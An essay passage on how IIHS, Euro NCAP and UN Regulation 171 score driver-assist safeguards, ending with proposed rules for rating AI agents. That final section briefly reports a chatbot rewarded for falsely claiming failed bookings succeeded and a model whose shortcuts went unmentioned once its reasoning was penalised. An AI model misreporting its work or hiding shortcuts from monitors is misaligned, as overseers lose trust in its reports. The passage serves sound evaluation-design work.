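An evaluator can estimate the risk by combining how often the car fails with how often drivers don't expect the failure. Suppose a fleet's records show that its cars fail to brake for a stopped vehicle once every 50,000 miles, and 60% of drivers in a staged test wrongly expect the car to brake. If the drivers who expect the failure always step in and the others never do, there will be a crash about every 83,000 miles. Both assumptions are crude, but an evaluator can test them, unlike a driver's statement that "I feel safe in this car".

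### How car safety bodies score safeguards

Car safety bodies mostly test the safeguards that are supposed to keep drivers involved, and they avoid asking drivers how comfortable they feel. Two of these bodies publish grades.

IIHS's engineers imitate the tricks and distractions that a monitor should detect. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), they cover the driver-facing camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel and have the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. They run nearly every test three times and count the worst result, so a safeguard that works two times out of three gets no credit for its average. A good rating in a category adds no penalty points, while lower ratings add these:

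| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Shared steering | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Restarting after a stop | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated lane changes | 5 | – | – |

"Safety features" means that the automation won't run unless the driver is wearing a seat belt and functions such as automatic emergency braking are active. Up to 9 points earns a good rating, 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal, and anything higher is poor.

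IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that one of the first 14 systems was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The category ratings in IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* imply 21 points for the best system, Lexus Teammate, and 130 for Tesla's Autopilot, which IIHS tested with software from before the 2023 recall. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 got 50, one point too many for a marginal rating. In January 2026 the list still contained only these 14 systems, none newer than model year 2024, so it can't show whether safeguards have improved.

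IIHS rated Ford's BlueCruise poor overall, mainly because of its safety features. However, BlueCruise and another Ford system had the best driver monitoring rating of the 14 systems (acceptable) and a good rating for attention reminders. BlueCruise was also the system in the San Antonio crash, where the driver's brief glances at the road kept resetting the distraction timer. In IIHS's eye-tracking test, the driver keeps looking down at the steering wheel. This makes that kind of inattention harder to hide but doesn't cover other kinds, so a car can pass without being able to detect repeated short glances.

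Mercedes-Benz, whose system got a poor rating, points out another limitation in Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), which is that the ratings cover safeguards against misuse and not how well the assistance performs. That is true, and a car with excellent safeguards could still steer badly, which is a reason to publish a second score for performance, roughly as Europe does.

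Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, gives Level 2 systems up to 100 points for vehicle assistance, meaning how well the car controls its speed and steering. It gives up to another 100 for driver engagement, meaning how well the car informs drivers and keeps them involved. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), updated in July, then counts only the lower of the two when vehicle assistance is ahead:

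$$\text{assistance competence} = \min(\text{vehicle assistance},\ \text{driver engagement})$$

A car's overall score can be the lower of its assistance and engagement scores, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 40 for engagement gets 40. Better steering would not raise the overall score until the carmaker improved engagement. In the effort model described earlier, a developer could make up for lost substance with appearance. Taking the lower score is a simple way to prevent this.

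The protocol also deals with known weaknesses of driver monitoring. A car earns no points for monitoring hands if its sensors detect only turning force on the wheel. It can earn up to 6 points for detecting repeated short glances away from the road and 8 for detecting phone use. It gets 4 bonus points for locking out a driver who is repeatedly distracted, though the total for detecting distraction can't exceed 20. Another 20 points depend on whether the automatic steering lets the driver steer around a pothole and stays on while they do.

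Some of the remaining engagement points are easier to earn by appearance. A system with "assist" in its name gets 10 points, twice as many as a car can earn for monitoring the driver's hands. A clear handbook earns 5. There is some reason to score names, since a misleading one may well cause overtrust, but nobody tests whether drivers who have read the handbook can predict what the car will do.

Euro NCAP runs a small forecast test in which the manufacturer, rather than the driver, makes the prediction. Before testers cover a car's sensors, the manufacturer fills in a questionnaire about the expected effects. If it declares that covering a sensor makes no difference, the testers repeat a braking or steering test with that sensor covered, and a car that fails gets no points for the sensor.

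The final grade adds assistance competence to a score out of 100 for safety backup, which covers blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance. A total of 160 earns "Very Good", 140 "Good", 120 "Moderate" and 100 "Entry". Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), which predates the current criteria, rated four of nine cars Very Good, two Good and three Moderate. Tesla's Model S got 94% for safety backup but only 30% for assistance competence, partly because of the name "Autopilot" and steering that resisted the driver. Its total of 124 was enough for Moderate. So Euro NCAP stops good steering from making up for poor driver engagement, but still allows good emergency braking to make up for it.

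These grades are separate from the better-known star rating, but since 2026 a car with assisted driving must earn at least half the points for both driver monitoring and shared steering to get any driver-monitoring points in its star rating. This gives a carmaker that cares only about stars some reason to improve both.

### Minimum rules and what they leave unchecked

Ratings only encourage carmakers to improve, whereas *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), sets minimum requirements for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. *UN Regulation No 171* warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to always work and to supervise it less.

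The original version requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for 5 seconds, the car must warn the driver to look at the road, and it must intensify the warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin an emergency response within 10 seconds of the stronger warning. A driver could therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the emergency response begins. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 650 metres in that time.

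The regulation allows a glance of as little as 0.2 seconds to count as looking back at the road, the same threshold Ford's system uses, but it also requires manufacturers to have some strategy for repeated short glances. The US has no comparable national standard. In April, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to have the monitoring improvements it wanted from Ford.

UNECE admits that monitors can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", so they may miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It also requires messages that help drivers understand what the car is about to do, but says that no regulator can guarantee that drivers read and understand educational material. A forecast test on a sample of owners would at least measure how many do.

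The rules are also becoming more permissive in some respects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a new series of amendments. In earlier discussions, Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but worried that the extensions to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres the car starts itself would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. A separate proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble highways without asking drivers to hold the wheel.

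There is little evidence that any of this makes drivers supervise better. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked in January whether anyone had shown that the earlier version of the regulation was safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The head of the task force replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the wider working group said the group would welcome safety data, but neither reply included any results.

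Carmakers' behaviour is easier to observe. IIHS found that over 70% of 2025 models did well in a newer test of automatic braking, as did over 77% of the 2026 models tested so far. The two groups contain different cars, and the test concerns crash prevention, not safeguards against misuse. Advertiser.ie's *BMW iX3 tops latest Euro NCAP Highway Assist test* describes a similar change in assisted driving. Euro NCAP found in 2018 and 2020 that some carmakers promised more than their cars could deliver, but every car in the next round balanced assistance with driver engagement. The problem returned with the Model S in 2025, so not all carmakers respond to the tests. A better grade also doesn't prove that drivers watch the road more.

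Drivers' feelings still matter, because people may turn off a safeguard that annoys them. In Honest John's *BMW X3 named 2026’s safest new car* (2026), Richard Billyeald of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, says that the benefit disappears if drivers reject the technology and switch it off. A safety body could ask how many drivers have disabled a feature and why, to take comfort into account without counting it as safety.

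### Rules for rating agents

The same ideas can make it harder for AI agents to earn good ratings by appearance. Five rules would help, though each has a drawback and none is foolproof.

**Raters should see the outcome as well as the agent's summary.** For example, they could see a list of every record the agent deleted next to its account of what it did. The best evidence comes from Chandna and colleagues' re-run of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. The model became much more accurate once it and its judge could see the full story, though Chandna and colleagues made other changes at the same time. Simulated users also rewarded a chatbot for claiming to have made bookings that had failed, because they couldn't see the error. Comparing a database before and after each of 200 tasks would take 50 hours, at 15 minutes per task.

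Outcomes can mislead raters too. An agent that deletes files without checking may happen to do no damage, and a careful one may fail because a server goes down. If raters reward only results, they will teach agents to take risks that usually succeed. Raters also need to see the agent's steps. Some outcomes, such as a customer leaving, come months too late to help.

A test of predictability should collect people's forecasts before showing them the result, because people who have seen what an agent did can easily believe they would have expected it. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their accuracy barely changed. A satisfaction survey would have detected only the increase in confidence. If ten people each forecast 200 cases at a minute per case, they would need about 33 hours in total, plus time to get to know the agent.

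Forecasts go out of date, which may be a bigger problem than the cost. A developer might update the model a month after the test and make the measurement obsolete. Repeating a small set of unusual cases after each update would be cheaper than repeating the whole test, but developers would soon learn which cases to expect.

**Evaluators should score safety and clarity separately.** One question should ask whether the agent did anything harmful or unauthorised, and another whether its plan and summary were easy to follow. Different people should answer them where possible, because a clear explanation may make a rater more lenient about the action. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the explanation that helped them catch fewer errors, so a single score for "quality" would have favoured the wrong design. The main added expense is the second group of raters.

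A developer choosing between two agents must still combine the scores, and a weighted average would let an appealing summary offset the harm of deleting an account. Counting the lower score, as Euro NCAP does, is better. A stricter alternative is to reject any agent that does too much harm and compare only the rest on clarity.

**Auditing a random sample in depth** would mean reading the whole log of each chosen task, inspecting the files and talking to the person who asked for the work. IIHS's researchers needed this kind of detail to discover that Tesla drivers were clearing reminders without paying more attention. Auditing 300 tasks at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, and even if all are clean, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Adding tasks that an AI grader flags as suspicious would catch more failures for the same effort, but the random sample is still necessary because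 only it can reveal what the grader misses.

Auditors can also miss faults, so a company could test them by planting known ones, such as 20 unauthorised deletions in copies of real logs. If the auditors find only 12, they are probably missing a large share of the real faults too. Auditors also need good records, which is why the NTSB wants Level 2 cars to store driver alerts, refused activations and system faults.

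**Developers should keep at least one measure out of training.** For example, they could train an agent on ratings of helpfulness and use forecasts of its behaviour in unusual cases only to check the finished agent. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off about the GPT-4o update when users' votes looked good, and the testers' unease was apparently never a training target. Training can also spoil a source of evidence. Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning in one training run, and a larger share of the model's shortcuts then went unmentioned. The drawback of keeping a measure out is that developers miss a chance to improve the agent, since training on accurate forecasts might make it easier to predict.

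A measure can become a target even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a bad agent has a 10% chance of passing the reserved test. If a developer keeps building bad versions until one passes, there is an 88% chance that one will pass within 20 attempts. The developer should therefore record every attempt, limit how many there are and replace the test cases regularly. An outside organisation could hold the cases, but it would need to be independent enough to report a failure even when that would delay a release.
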